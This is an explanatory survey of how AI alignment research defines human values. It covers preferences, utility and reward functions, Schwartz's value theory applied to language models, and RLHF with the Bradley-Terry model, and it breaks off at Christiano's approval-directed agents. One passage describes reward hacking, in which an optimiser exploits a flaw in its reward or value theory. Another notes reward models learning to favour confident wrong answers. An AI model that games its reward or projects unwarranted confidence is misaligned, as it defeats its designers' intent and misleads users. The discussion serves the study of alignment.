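# Theories of human values built for AI alignment

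## What AI alignment asks of a theory of human values

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with the values of one or more people. Most of it concerns methods for training systems, testing them, and correcting them when they go wrong. A smaller part concerns what values are. Engineers who want a system to learn people's values, or who want to judge it by those values, have to decide what counts as a value, where in a person's behaviour or mind to look for one, and what to do when the evidence conflicts. Since the early 2000s, alignment researchers and some philosophers and psychologists have proposed answers. Some proposals identify a person's values with her choices, others with what she would want after much more learning and reflection, and others with structures that reward has built up in her brain. These proposals disagree, so systems that followed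 different ones would treat the same person differently.

An instruction to do what people value mostly works between people, because the listener already shares the speaker's sense of good and bad. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out that what is good or bad is not obvious to a machine, which needs specific criteria. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) likewise call terms such as "human values" notoriously imprecise, and find it unclear how to make them precise enough for a machine.

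Much alignment research has gone ahead without settling what values are. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 alignment papers from 2016 to 2024. It counted 79% that neither defined nor described values, 82% that used preferences as a stand-in, and 87% that relied on maximising a utility function, explicitly or not. These figures are less reliable than they look. The sample consists of papers that cite four famous works, most of them about training on human feedback, so preferences were bound to dominate. The annotators also disagreed a fair amount. They gave the same answer about whether a paper defines value 75% of the time, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged only 0.22. Still, a survey built differently found a similar lack of clear definitions. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay,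 De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 papers and found that writers used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably for what a system should align with.

### The basic terms

A *value theory* here is an account of what human values are, as opposed to a list of things worth having. A crude example is that people value whatever they would buy if they understood the product labels. An *extraction method* is a procedure that turns facts about people into a statement of their values. For example, a researcher could explain the labels to some shoppers and record what they buy. *Value learning* is the design of AI systems that learn human values and then act on them, such as an assistant that studies those purchases and does the shopping.

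A *preference* is a ranking of one option above another, as when Ana prefers tea to coffee. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that this may mean that Ana tends to choose tea, that she likes tea more, or that she judges tea better all things considered. Economists who work with *revealed preferences* use the first meaning and infer the ranking from what she orders. The ranking leaves out her reason in all three cases. McKinlay and colleagues suggest distinguishing preferences, goals and values by how abstract they are. Someone who values health (a value) may set out to cycle to work (a goal), and so rank a flat with a bicycle shed above one without (a preference).

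A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. If Ana's utility function gives tea 10, coffee 6 and nothing 0, she prefers tea to coffee, and she prefers a guaranteed coffee to a coin flip between tea and nothing, since 6 is higher than the average of 10 and 0. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences, including preferences between gambles, obey a few consistency axioms. The theorem does not show that real people obey the axioms, or that Ana's brain computes the numbers.

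The two remaining terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A *reward function* is the rule that scores each state or action as it occurs. Teaching slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), an American engineering college, use a grid in which the program loses 0.04 for each step and gains or loses 1 at the end. In the usual formalism, the utility of a whole history is the sum of its rewards:

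$$U(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_T,a_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(s_t,a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $a_t$ the action. A *value function* gives the total reward that the program can expect from a given state onwards. If three steps at −0.04 lie between it and the +1, and every move works, that state has a value of 0.88. So a value function measures how promising a position is under a reward function that somebody has already supplied. It is not an account of anybody's values, although the shared word invites the mistake, and the same slides offer "utility function" as another name for it, which does not help.

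The word "reward" is even more ambiguous. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several things AI researchers have meant by it: the intrinsic desirability of a state, a biological signal that drives learning, the usefulness of a state as a means to something else, and a way of specifying a goal. "The human reward function" in a paper about learning it may therefore refer to any of these.

This slippage affects how engineers build AI systems. Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare the model's answers, a program fits a reward function to the comparisons, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. OpenAI asked the raters for its model InstructGPT to consider helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that the procedure then merged their judgements into a single reward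 signal. A rater's moral conviction and her taste for short answers are recorded as the same kind of data, and later steps can't separate them.

### Three questions that run together

People who argue about "human values" in alignment are often answering different questions. The psychological question is what people in fact care about. The philosophical question is what is good, or good for a particular person. The alignment question is what an AI system should take as its target.

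*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), a study of online platforms, gives an example in which the answers differ. Someone at a party puts potato chips within your reach, and you absent-mindedly keep eating until the bowl is almost empty. Now suppose the host has a household robot whose job is to keep the bowls full.

You wanted the chips while they were within reach, and you also wanted to save your appetite for dinner. A good psychological theory should have room for both desires. Whether more chips would be good for you is a separate question. A philosopher who thinks that a good life consists of pleasure may answer it differently from one who puts health or self-command first, and data about your snacking won't settle their dispute. What the robot should do is a third question. Even if everyone agrees that you would be better off without the chips, it doesn't follow that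 the robot should hide them. You are an adult, the host asked for full bowls, and other guests are hungry. Perhaps the robot should refill the bowl and move it out of your reach if you ask.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* models a person eating as two systems, one impulsive and one far-sighted, and treats the far-sighted system's preferences as the person's actual preferences. That is a sensible choice for someone designing a platform, but it doesn't follow from the record of who ate what, which would look the same if one treated the impulsive system's preferences as the actual ones.

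The alignment question can also be answered before the other two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow normative standards suited to their social roles, such as the standards of a good assistant, and that the people with a stake in a system should agree on those standards. This proposal is compatible with almost any view about the psychology of values. Smart and colleagues quote a blunter position from Burns and colleagues, who assumed in 2023 that a superhuman AI researcher can be aligned well enough to avoid catastrophe without first solving the hard philosophical questions about human values. If they are right, a full theory of values can come later, but alignment still needs a target, because avoiding catastrophe presupposes some view of which outcomes are catastrophic.

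### Why a good theory in words may not be enough

Psychology is the obvious place for an engineer to look for a theory of values. But in *Literature Review*, a 2019 survey of what AI safety researchers have written about human values, Turchin and Denkenberger warn that most psychological theories are "verbal, informal and underdefined" and need adapting first. This criticism applies less to some theories than to others. McKinlay and colleagues found that most of the papers they reviewed took their account of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which they attribute partly to a structure that machines can implement easily. Still, the general worry is sound, because psychologists and engineers use theories for different purposes. A psychologist may want to explain why groups of people differ on average, and her readers will fill small gaps with common sense. An engineer needs an answer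 for each case the system meets, including cases that nobody thought of.

A theory of human values for AI alignment must first be precise. Everyone wants a self-driving car to drive safely and smoothly, but a programmer can learn very little from that phrase about what the car should do at a particular junction. The word "helpful" also leaves a computation unstated. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, to judge whether an action helped someone, you have to estimate what the person was trying to achieve and then work out whether the action brought it closer. A theory for engineers has to spell out that computation or give the machine some way to learn it.

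Language models have eased this demand considerably. They use many evaluative words in the right contexts, so a developer can now write "be helpful" and get sensible behaviour most of the time. But the developer still has no statement of what the system takes helpfulness to be. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects to values written as plain text for this reason, since the text involves no commitment to any account of what values are. The developer relies on the system's interpretation of the word instead of a theory, and nobody has checked that interpretation.

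A theory also has to apply to situations that no one has met, and preferences alone are a poor guide to these. Suppose a woman takes the bus instead of a taxi fifty mornings in a row. If she was saving money, whether she will want the new driverless shuttle depends on the fare. If she dislikes making conversation with drivers, she will probably love it. Her fifty choices fit either explanation. Utility functions have the same problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One utility function explains this by rating apples above oranges. Another assigns a utility of 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases. Both fit the observations perfectly, but the second can't predict what the shopper will buy the next day. Something besides the data has to rule it out, and providing that is a large part of what a value theory is for.

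The last demand has no real counterpart in psychology. An AI system may search very hard for whatever scores highest, and such a search tends to find the theory's mistakes. Imagine a theory that rates 999 possible plans correctly and wildly overrates the thousandth. Only one plan in a thousand is misrated, which is superb for a scientific theory, but a system that always takes the top-rated plan will choose that one every time. Searching more plans makes the problem worse, because there are more chances that the theory overrates one. Alignment researchers call the everyday version reward hacking, where a program exploits a loophole in its reward function to collect the reward without doing what its designers wanted. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm applied the argument to moral philosophy and, according to Turchin and Denkenberger, showed that some known moral theories, and probably all of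 them, would be unsafe if built into a powerful optimiser.

How much these demands matter depends on how the theory will be used. Garriga Alonso (2019), in *Ambitious Value Learning*, describes the traditional agenda of AI safety as an attempt to learn or write down all of human values and later give them to an AI to maximise. Under that plan, every gap in the theory matters. Rohin Shah contrasts it with narrow value learning, which aims at the behaviour people want in one limited domain, without the expectation that the result will carry over to new circumstances. A program that learns how you like your email sorted needs only a very rough model of your values. *Value Learning*, a series of posts by Shah and others, questions whether the ambitious plan is feasible and re-examines the arguments for using utility functions at all. The main question is whether advanced systems will pursue long-term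 goals single-mindedly. Garriga Alonso writes that anyone who expects them to has almost no way to solve the problem other than ambitious value learning.

### Turchin and Denkenberger's map

In their 2019 survey, Turchin and Denkenberger use the term "AGI-conscious" for theories created specifically to help with AI alignment. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a human's. The survey covers writing up to the beginning of 2019 and concentrates on people who identify themselves as AGI safety researchers and agree that superintelligent AI is possible and dangerous. Its abstract counts 22 authors, but its list has 23 entries, two of them for joint work.

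The survey sorts the theories in three ways. One is by the complexity of the values they describe. In the simplest theories, people have a single desire, for pleasure, or two drives, survival and reproduction. In the most complex, a person's values are a vast matrix of associations between all her concepts and rewards. That theory can be stated in a sentence, but it counts as complex because the matrix itself is so large.

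Another scale runs from behaviourist to internalist theories. Behaviourists hold that values appear only in behaviour, such as choice or approval. Paul Christiano's proposal is close to the behaviourist end, because it replaces any talk of inner values with a rating: an AI should take the action a human would rate highest after long consideration. Internalists hold that values exist inside the brain, whether or not anyone can see them. Gordon Worley ties values to conscious experience and thinks that part of them is hidden from outside observers and perhaps from the person too. Behaviourist theories usually include a method for extracting values, which is one reason the survey finds theory and method hard to tell apart.

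Finally, theories differ in how much they depend on human psychology. Vanessa Kosoy expects aliens to have values too, and conjectures that a simple mathematical theory of imperfect rationality could define values well enough for practical use. Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay start instead from seven emotional systems that humans share with other mammals, including fear, care and play. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that the general theories, though they look cleaner, may contain hidden assumptions about human minds, for example that a mind is stable, unified and consistent.

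The survey maps opinion as it stood in early 2019, without running experiments or scoring the theories against data, and it describes its two main scales as not strict. It reproduces Kaj Sotala's criteria for a theory of values, which include being psychologically realistic, testable and able to extend existing values to new ones, but does not apply them to the theories. The entries range from several pages on Stuart Armstrong to one sentence on Alexandra Surdina's finding that moral judgements drift over time. The survey's opening claim, that most safety researchers think "human values" needs further formalising, fits poorly with some of the views it lists. Eric Drexler thinks it seems impossible to define human values in a generally acceptable way, Roman Yampolskiy doubts that anyone can program them into a machine, and Christiano's proposal does without them.

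## Schwartz's psychological theory of values and its use on AI systems

AI researchers borrow Shalom Schwartz's theory of values more often than any other. Schwartz, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published it in 1992, long before work on aligning chatbots began, to explain how people and societies differ in what they find important. Psychologists have since tested it on samples from more than 80 countries. Theories written for AI alignment are rarely tested this way, so Schwartz's is a good standard of comparison for them.

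In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance, and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Achievement is a value by this definition, but running a marathon in April is not, because it is a goal for one particular situation. Norms and attitudes usually concern particular acts or objects, which people judge by their values. People also rank their values, so two people with the same values can choose differently if they rank them differently.

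Schwartz derives ten basic values from three requirements he thinks every human group faces: meeting its members' biological needs, coordinating their actions, and surviving as a group. Conformity, for example, comes from the needs for coordination and group survival, because people have trouble living together if they never restrain hurtful impulses. The derivation doesn't prove that there are exactly ten values. Someone else could start from the same requirements and stop at seven, and Schwartz himself later expanded the list to nineteen.

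| Basic value | Central goal | Narrower values in the later theory |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Same |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Same |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Same |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Personal; societal |
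| Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break norms | Interpersonal; rules |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Same |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one often deals with | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and nature | Concern; tolerance; nature |

The table lists the values in their order around a circle, so the last, universalism, is next to the first, self-direction. Neighbouring values have compatible motives. Tradition and conformity, for example, both lead people to submit to outside expectations, so one act can serve both. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict, as when someone's pursuit of her own success takes time from people who need her help. Schwartz summarises the circle with two axes. One runs from self-enhancement (power, achievement) to self-transcendence (benevolence, universalism),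 and the other from openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity, tradition).

The circular arrangement of the values makes the theory testable. If a behaviour has its highest correlation with universalism and its lowest with power, its correlations with the other eight values should fall steadily around the circle from universalism to power. A researcher who knows the two extremes can therefore predict the order of all ten.

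The borders between the values are a matter of convenience. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) compare the circle to the continuum of colours, which people can divide as finely as they like. They divided the circle into nineteen values, adding face (protecting one's public image) and humility, and could tell all nineteen apart in data from 6,059 people in ten countries. Finer divisions sometimes matter. An earlier study in Italy, Spain and Germany found that people who valued societal security tended to think immigration had bad consequences, while valuing personal security did not predict their view.

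### From questionnaire to profile

In the oldest questionnaire, people rate abstract words such as "equality" from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). In later versions, they read short portraits of people, such as someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and report how much each person resembles them. The European Social Survey uses 21 such portraits, three for universalism and two for every other value. A value's raw score is the average rating of its items.

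Raw scores are hard to compare, because, as *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* notes, some people rate most values highly and others only a few. GESIS, a German institute that documents survey scales, therefore recommends centring the scores when researchers compare people's priorities or correlate values with other variables. The researcher subtracts a person's average over all items from the raw score for each value:

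$$c_v = r_v - \bar{r}$$

where $r_v$ is the raw score for value $v$ and $\bar{r}$ the person's own average. Take two invented respondents on a scale from 1 to 6.

| | Average of all items | Benevolence, raw | Benevolence, centred | Achievement, raw | Achievement, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leila | 5.0 | 5.5 | +0.5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Tom | 3.0 | 4.5 | +1.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

Leila rates benevolence higher than Tom does, but Tom gives it higher priority relative to his other values. Schwartz prefers the centred figure because most actions serve some values at the expense of others, so a person's relative priorities are what matter. But centring discards each person's average. Tom may care less than Leila about nearly everything, or he may just avoid the top of the scale, and his centred scores would look the same either way. Borg and Bardi, in *Should ratings of the importance of personal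 values be centered?*, found that centring also makes the circle rounder. They could still recover the circle from raw ratings by adding a dimension for how high people rate everything, so the circle isn't merely a product of centring.

### How well the theory holds up on people

The theory's main strength is its cross-cultural evidence. Schwartz reports support for the circle in samples from 67 nations, and *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) extends the evidence to 82 countries. Individuals differ a great deal in their priorities, but the average priorities of most societies follow a similar order. Researchers in 18 countries also added values they thought might be missing from the list, but these fit within the existing ten values and did not reveal an eleventh.

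The questionnaires measure individuals much less precisely than groups. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares four of them by Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the items for one value. Psychologists usually hope for 0.7 or more. The 21-portrait version averages 0.57, and the newest version averages 0.77 for the ten values. Two items can't both cover a broad value and get closely matching answers. An assistant with one user can't average out the noise in those answers the way a survey of thousands can.

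Values modestly predict behaviour. In one experiment, 90 participants in Israel divided money with an anonymous partner, and cooperating meant giving up a little so that the partner got the most. Cooperation correlated with valuing benevolence at 0.38 and with valuing power at −0.37. Among people high in benevolence and low in power, 87% cooperated, compared with 35% to 43% in the other groups. In a sample of about 2,850 voters from the Rome region in the Italian election of 2001, voting for the centre-right correlated with valuing universalism at −0.28 and with valuing security at 0.20. Income, education, age and the other background variables each correlated with the vote at less than 0.08, and values explained almost three times as much of the variation in voting as the standard five personality traits.

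These correlations are respectable for psychology, but squaring them shows that benevolence accounts for about 14% of the variation in the game and universalism for about 8% in the election. The studies also can't show that values cause behaviour. For that, Schwartz relies on experiments by Verplanken and Holland, which found that bringing certain values to people's minds changed what they did. According to Schwartz, even seeing words related to a value in a puzzle makes that value more likely to influence what a person does. So the experiments are evidence that values affect behaviour, but also that the situation partly determines which values a person acts on.

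### The theory applied to language models

In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) write that the theory appeals to AI researchers largely because it has empirical support from around the world and treats values as a system in which some support each other and others conflict. They recommend it only as a starting point, because its values are too abstract to determine behaviour. Concern for others, for example, may lead one person to defend a polluting factory because it brings the community jobs, and a neighbour to oppose it because the pollution harms the community.

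Several studies of 2026 nevertheless take Schwartz's categories over unchanged and apply them to AI models. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, reasoned that if values form a system, pushing a model towards one of them should move others too. They generated social scenarios for 12 countries, each with an action that expressed or suppressed a value, for a total of 29,568 items. Four models rated the actions before and after Chen and Shen steered them with prompts containing two, four or eight examples. This gave a shift for every value on every item. They then correlated the shifts of each pair of values and condensed the results into a single score:

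$$\text{nVAT}=\frac{\lVert R\rVert_F}{\sqrt{|V|}}$$

where $R$ is the table of correlations, $\lVert R\rVert_F$ the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and $|V|$ the number of values, here ten. A high score means that the values move in step.

The prompts varied widely in how far they moved their target value. The most effective one, which told Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to play down hedonism, lowered that value's score by 0.83 on a scale from −1 to 1. Prompts against stimulation raised GPT-4o-mini's score for it instead. The nVAT scores ranged only from 0.09 to 0.15. Chen and Shen stress that interventions with similar effects on the target could have different side effects. They also stress that the most entangled values, often conformity, tradition and security, are close together on Schwartz's circle, and they take this closeness as evidence that the models' trade-offs follow the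 structure of human values.

The evidence for this is weak. Squaring the correlations removes their sign, so the score treats positive and negative correlations between values the same way, even though Schwartz's circle is a theory about that difference. The effects also look small. An nVAT of 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.04, assuming the calculation omits each value's correlation with itself, as it must for scores below 1 to be possible.

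Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, worked on how to measure the strength with which a text expresses a value. The common method is to ask a language model for a score. They took 10,000 texts for each of Schwartz's values, had several models score them from −10 to 10, and found that the sign flipped in 48% of cases, so that one model took a text to support a value and another took it to oppose it. They then had models rank texts against each other, mostly in pairs, and fitted a strength $\theta$ to each text so that

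$$P(i \text{ ranks above } j)=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}$$

Ranking cut the sign flips to 29% and raised agreement with human labels on the sign from 82.5% to 86.8%. Kim and colleagues also build value profiles from what people write and use them to steer models. Steering with these profiles improved one model's predictions on an opinion survey, in the best example from 44.5% to 57.4%.

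This improves on asking for scores, but 29% is still a lot of disagreement about whether a text is for or against something. Kim and colleagues also depart from Schwartz's theory by fitting the strengths separately for each value, so a 6 for security and a 4 for hedonism don't show that the writer puts security first. Schwartz centres his scores to measure that ranking.

A model's written answers may differ from what it does when it has tools and a job to finish. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng et al., 2026) contains 4,335 tasks, each with a hidden conflict between two values, set in 394 simulated software environments. Psychologists vetted the tasks, and a language model scored everything the agent did against a rubric for each value. The benchmark covers 28 value systems. On Schwartz's system, 14 models averaged highest on security (6.93), self-direction (6.80) and universalism (6.49), and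 lowest on hedonism (4.96), stimulation (5.00) and benevolence (5.23). The low benevolence score may be less bad than it sounds, because Schwartz defines benevolence as care for the people one often deals with, and it isn't clear who those people are for a software agent.

Dong and colleagues then kept the model fixed and changed only the harness, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools and instructions. Conformity ranked seventh among Claude Sonnet 4.6's priorities in a basic harness and second in another called OpenClaw. Across 93 comparisons, which included other value systems, changing the harness moved a score by more than 2 points in 26% of cases. That is more than the distance between security and hedonism above. Schwartz's values are supposed to hold across situations, so it is doubtful that the benchmark measures values in his sense.

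### How far to trust a survey of a machine

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had already found similar instability in simpler tests. They tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Geert Hofstede's survey of national cultures and a set of international opinion questions. As with Schwartz's questionnaire, researchers give a model a survey written for humans and interpret its answers as its values.

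They first changed only the format of 180 opinion questions, by reversing the order of the options or by asking for the text of an answer instead of its number. The models' answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries on the same questions. In a hiring exercise, models rated cover letters rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. When the models had to give reasons before the rating, their preference between long-term and short-term orientation shifted by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. They also told models to answer as people from a given country would. With a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. With an optimised prompt, they were 1.94 times as far.

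Mazeika and colleagues claimed that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues found such a ranking when they made the model choose between countries, but when they added a "no preference" option, the model chose it in every comparison.

These results don't rule out that models have some stable tendencies, and Khan and colleagues say that surveys of this sort may still work in narrow cases. The study compares the models' shifts with differences between countries. It would be fairer to compare them with how far people shift under the same changes, since people are also sensitive to the format of a question. The models tested are now old, but Dong and colleagues found comparable swings in models from 2026, so anyone who reports a Schwartz profile for an AI system should at least repeat the measurement in several formats.

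### What a profile can decide

Using the questionnaire is easier to justify when the profile belongs to a person and the AI system has to act on it. Suppose Tom has an assistant that manages his bookings and knows his scores. While he is on a plane and cannot be reached, a conference offers him a speaking slot on Friday and wants an answer within the hour. His sister asks whether he can look after her children on Friday during her operation.

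Tom scores two points higher on benevolence than on achievement, so if the assistant has to guess, it should guess that he would rather help his sister. The scores are useful here, since a different user might well want the slot. But the conference organiser may be an old friend in a difficult spot, and then benevolence supports both answers. The assistant also can't tell from the scores how much help outweighs how large a boost to his career, and his sister may have four other people to ask. The questionnaires deliberately leave out context, and Schwartz accepts that people's priorities at work can vary around their general ones. The profile also doesn't show whether the assistant may decline an invitation in Tom's name. The assistant should probably ask the organiser for a few more hours and show Tom both messages when he lands, and it doesn't need his scores to work that out.

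Schwartz designed the profile to compare people, and it does that well. Trouble starts when a designer gives it to an optimiser as a target. The obvious way is to use the centred scores as weights and have the system maximise

$$U(x)=\sum_v c_v\, s_v(x)$$

where $s_v(x)$ measures how far an outcome $x$ serves value $v$. Leila's centred score for achievement is −0.5, so this system would count each of her successes as a loss, although she rated achievement 4.5 out of 6. Raw scores would avoid that absurdity. The designer would still have to invent $s_v$, about which the questionnaire contains nothing, and a powerful optimiser would find the outcomes that the invention overrates.

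Still, a designer who replaces Schwartz's theory with one made for alignment usually gives up a lot of evidence. Schwartz proposed a definite order of ten values, which data from dozens of countries could have contradicted. His results can also be used to check other methods. If a value-learning system inferred priorities for a whole country that were nothing like the ranking most societies share, its designers would have good reason to suspect the system.

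Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks alignment researchers need much more of psychology than Schwartz's theory. In a 2022 essay on the heterogeneity of human value types, he argues that researchers tend to treat values as one kind of thing, though psychologists study many kinds, from tastes in food and partners to moral, political and religious commitments. A method that aligns a system with one kind may fail on another. For example, Tom might dislike fish but eat it if it is cheap enough, while a friend who keeps a religious ban on pork won't eat it at any price. A program that learns trade-offs from purchases can model Tom's dislike but will misrepresent the ban. Schwartz's list covers the ban, under tradition, but has almost no place for tastes like Tom's.

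Miller is right that people hold many kinds of values, and testing a system only on shopping choices shows nothing about how it handles religious ones. But his argument also makes the engineer's job harder, because a system that recognises twenty kinds of value needs a way to decide between them when they conflict, and psychology doesn't supply one.

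## Values as what people choose or approve

Economists can avoid weighing different kinds of value against each other by recording which option a person chooses and ignoring her reasons. The American economist Paul Samuelson developed this approach, called revealed preference, in the 1930s and 1940s. Suppose Ana has £10 and buys a cookbook when she could have bought a novel for the same price. She has revealed that she prefers the cookbook. If she buys the novel the next day at the same prices, no fixed ranking explains both purchases. But if her purchases never contradict each other, either directly or through a chain of comparisons, an economist can find a utility function that fits all of them.

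Samuelson wanted a theory of what consumers buy. It becomes a theory of values only if we add that a person's values are nothing more than the ranking behind her choices. There are well-known reasons to doubt this even for shoppers. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, mentions that people often say one thing and do another, that circumstances limit what they can choose, and that an act may sacrifice one value for another. Still, most working alignment methods imply something close to this theory, though the researchers who use them rarely state it.

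### From purchases to reward models

Real people sometimes pick the option they like less, so researchers who infer preferences from data usually add some randomness. In the most common version, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss under the name Boltzmann rationality, the probability of a choice $c$ grows exponentially with its expected utility:

$$P(c)\propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]}$$

If $\beta$ is zero, the person chooses at random. As $\beta$ grows, she comes closer and closer to always choosing the best option.

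*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this idea to teach simulated robots tasks for which it is hard to write a reward function by hand, such as a backflip. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the robot and reported which was better. A neural network learned a reward function from the answers while the robot practised to maximise the predicted reward. About an hour of human feedback was enough. The person gains nothing from the clip she chooses, so strictly speaking she states a preference rather than revealing one, but the mathematics is the same for both.

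With only two options, and $\beta$ set to 1, the exponential rule becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

Kim and colleagues used the same formula to rank texts by how strongly they express a value. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to the Elo system for rating chess players, in which the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

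Say someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a shirt, and the reward model currently gives answer A a reward of 2.0 and answer B a reward of 0.6. Then

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{2.0}+e^{0.6}}=\frac{7.39}{7.39+1.82}\approx 0.80$$

The model predicts that a rater will choose A about 80% of the time. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If she picks A, the penalty is 0.22, and training widens the gap between the two rewards a little. If she picks B, the penalty is 1.62, and training narrows the gap by about four times as much. If 80% of a large group of raters pick A, the gap settles at $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, whatever their reasons were.

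*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and rank the model's outputs. It trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

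Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure aligns the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values. They did not claim to have a theory of values, but the training gave the model no other target, so the contractors' preferences in effect took the place of one. Newer methods have not changed this much. Direct preference optimisation, for example, skips the separate reward model but learns from the same kind of comparisons. In some projects, another language model makes the comparisons, so they aren't any person's choices.

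### What the formula assumes about people

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, not a claim that human values are literally a single number. That is a fair defence of statisticians who use the model. But a system trained to maximise the fitted reward will ignore anything the reward leaves out, so it matters what people would have to be like for the formula to be exactly right.

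The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that raters judge every answer on a single scale. Suppose they prefer A to B 80% of the time, and B to C 80% of the time. Each preference has odds of 4 to 1, and the formula multiplies them to predict that raters will prefer A to C with odds of 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. But real people's preferences sometimes form a cycle, in which they prefer C to A. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), such cycles occur when different attributes dominate different comparisons. For instance, a rater might choose A over B for its accuracy, B over C for its clarity, and C over A because it is much shorter. If she makes each of these choices 80% of the time, the formula fits them best by giving all three answers the same reward, which wrongly implies that she has no preference between them.

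The single scale also has no fixed zero. Adding 100 to both rewards in the wine example doesn't change the prediction, which depends only on the difference between them. Christiano and colleagues had to normalise their rewards for this reason. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves the stronger result that one can add a different constant for every prompt without changing any prediction. So comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't show whether a good answer about a wine stain matters more than a good answer about chest pain.

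The formula also requires tastes to be stable over time and the same from one rater to the next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of annotator effects among its assumptions and says that these are often violated in practice. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Some of the mismatches may be due to carelessness, and some may reflect real disagreement. If 80% of choices favor A over B, each rater may be choosing A 80% of the time, or four out of five raters may always choose A while the fifth always chooses B. The reward model learns the same gap between the scores of A and B in both cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise comparisons alone can't identify such a mixture of raters and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

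Finally, people's only mistakes would have to be random noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula by assuming that the perceived difference between two answers is the true difference plus random error. The error follows a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution, with the same spread for every comparison. Under this assumption, people almost never get an easy comparison wrong. Christiano and colleagues didn't believe that, so they added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. In the wine example, this lowers the prediction from 80% to 77%, and the prediction can't exceed 95% however large the gap is.

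Random errors roughly cancel out in a large dataset, but biases don't. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If many raters do this, the reward model learns that people value confidence, and nothing in the comparisons marks this as a mistake. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind reinforces the error. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment with language models, concedes that good scores from the same raters who trained a model don't show that their ratings capture "what we really care about". Calling the raters' taste for confidence a bias requires some idea of their values that doesn't come from their choices. Researchers who try to infer goals from imperfect behaviour face this problem too.

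### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, had earlier proposed a design that relies on human judgement even more openly. It has an overseer, whom he calls Hugh, and an AI agent called Arthur. For each action he could take, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate it if Hugh considered it at length. Then he takes the action with the highest expected rating:

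$$a^{*}=\arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\left[\text{rating}_{\text{Hugh}}(a)\right]$$

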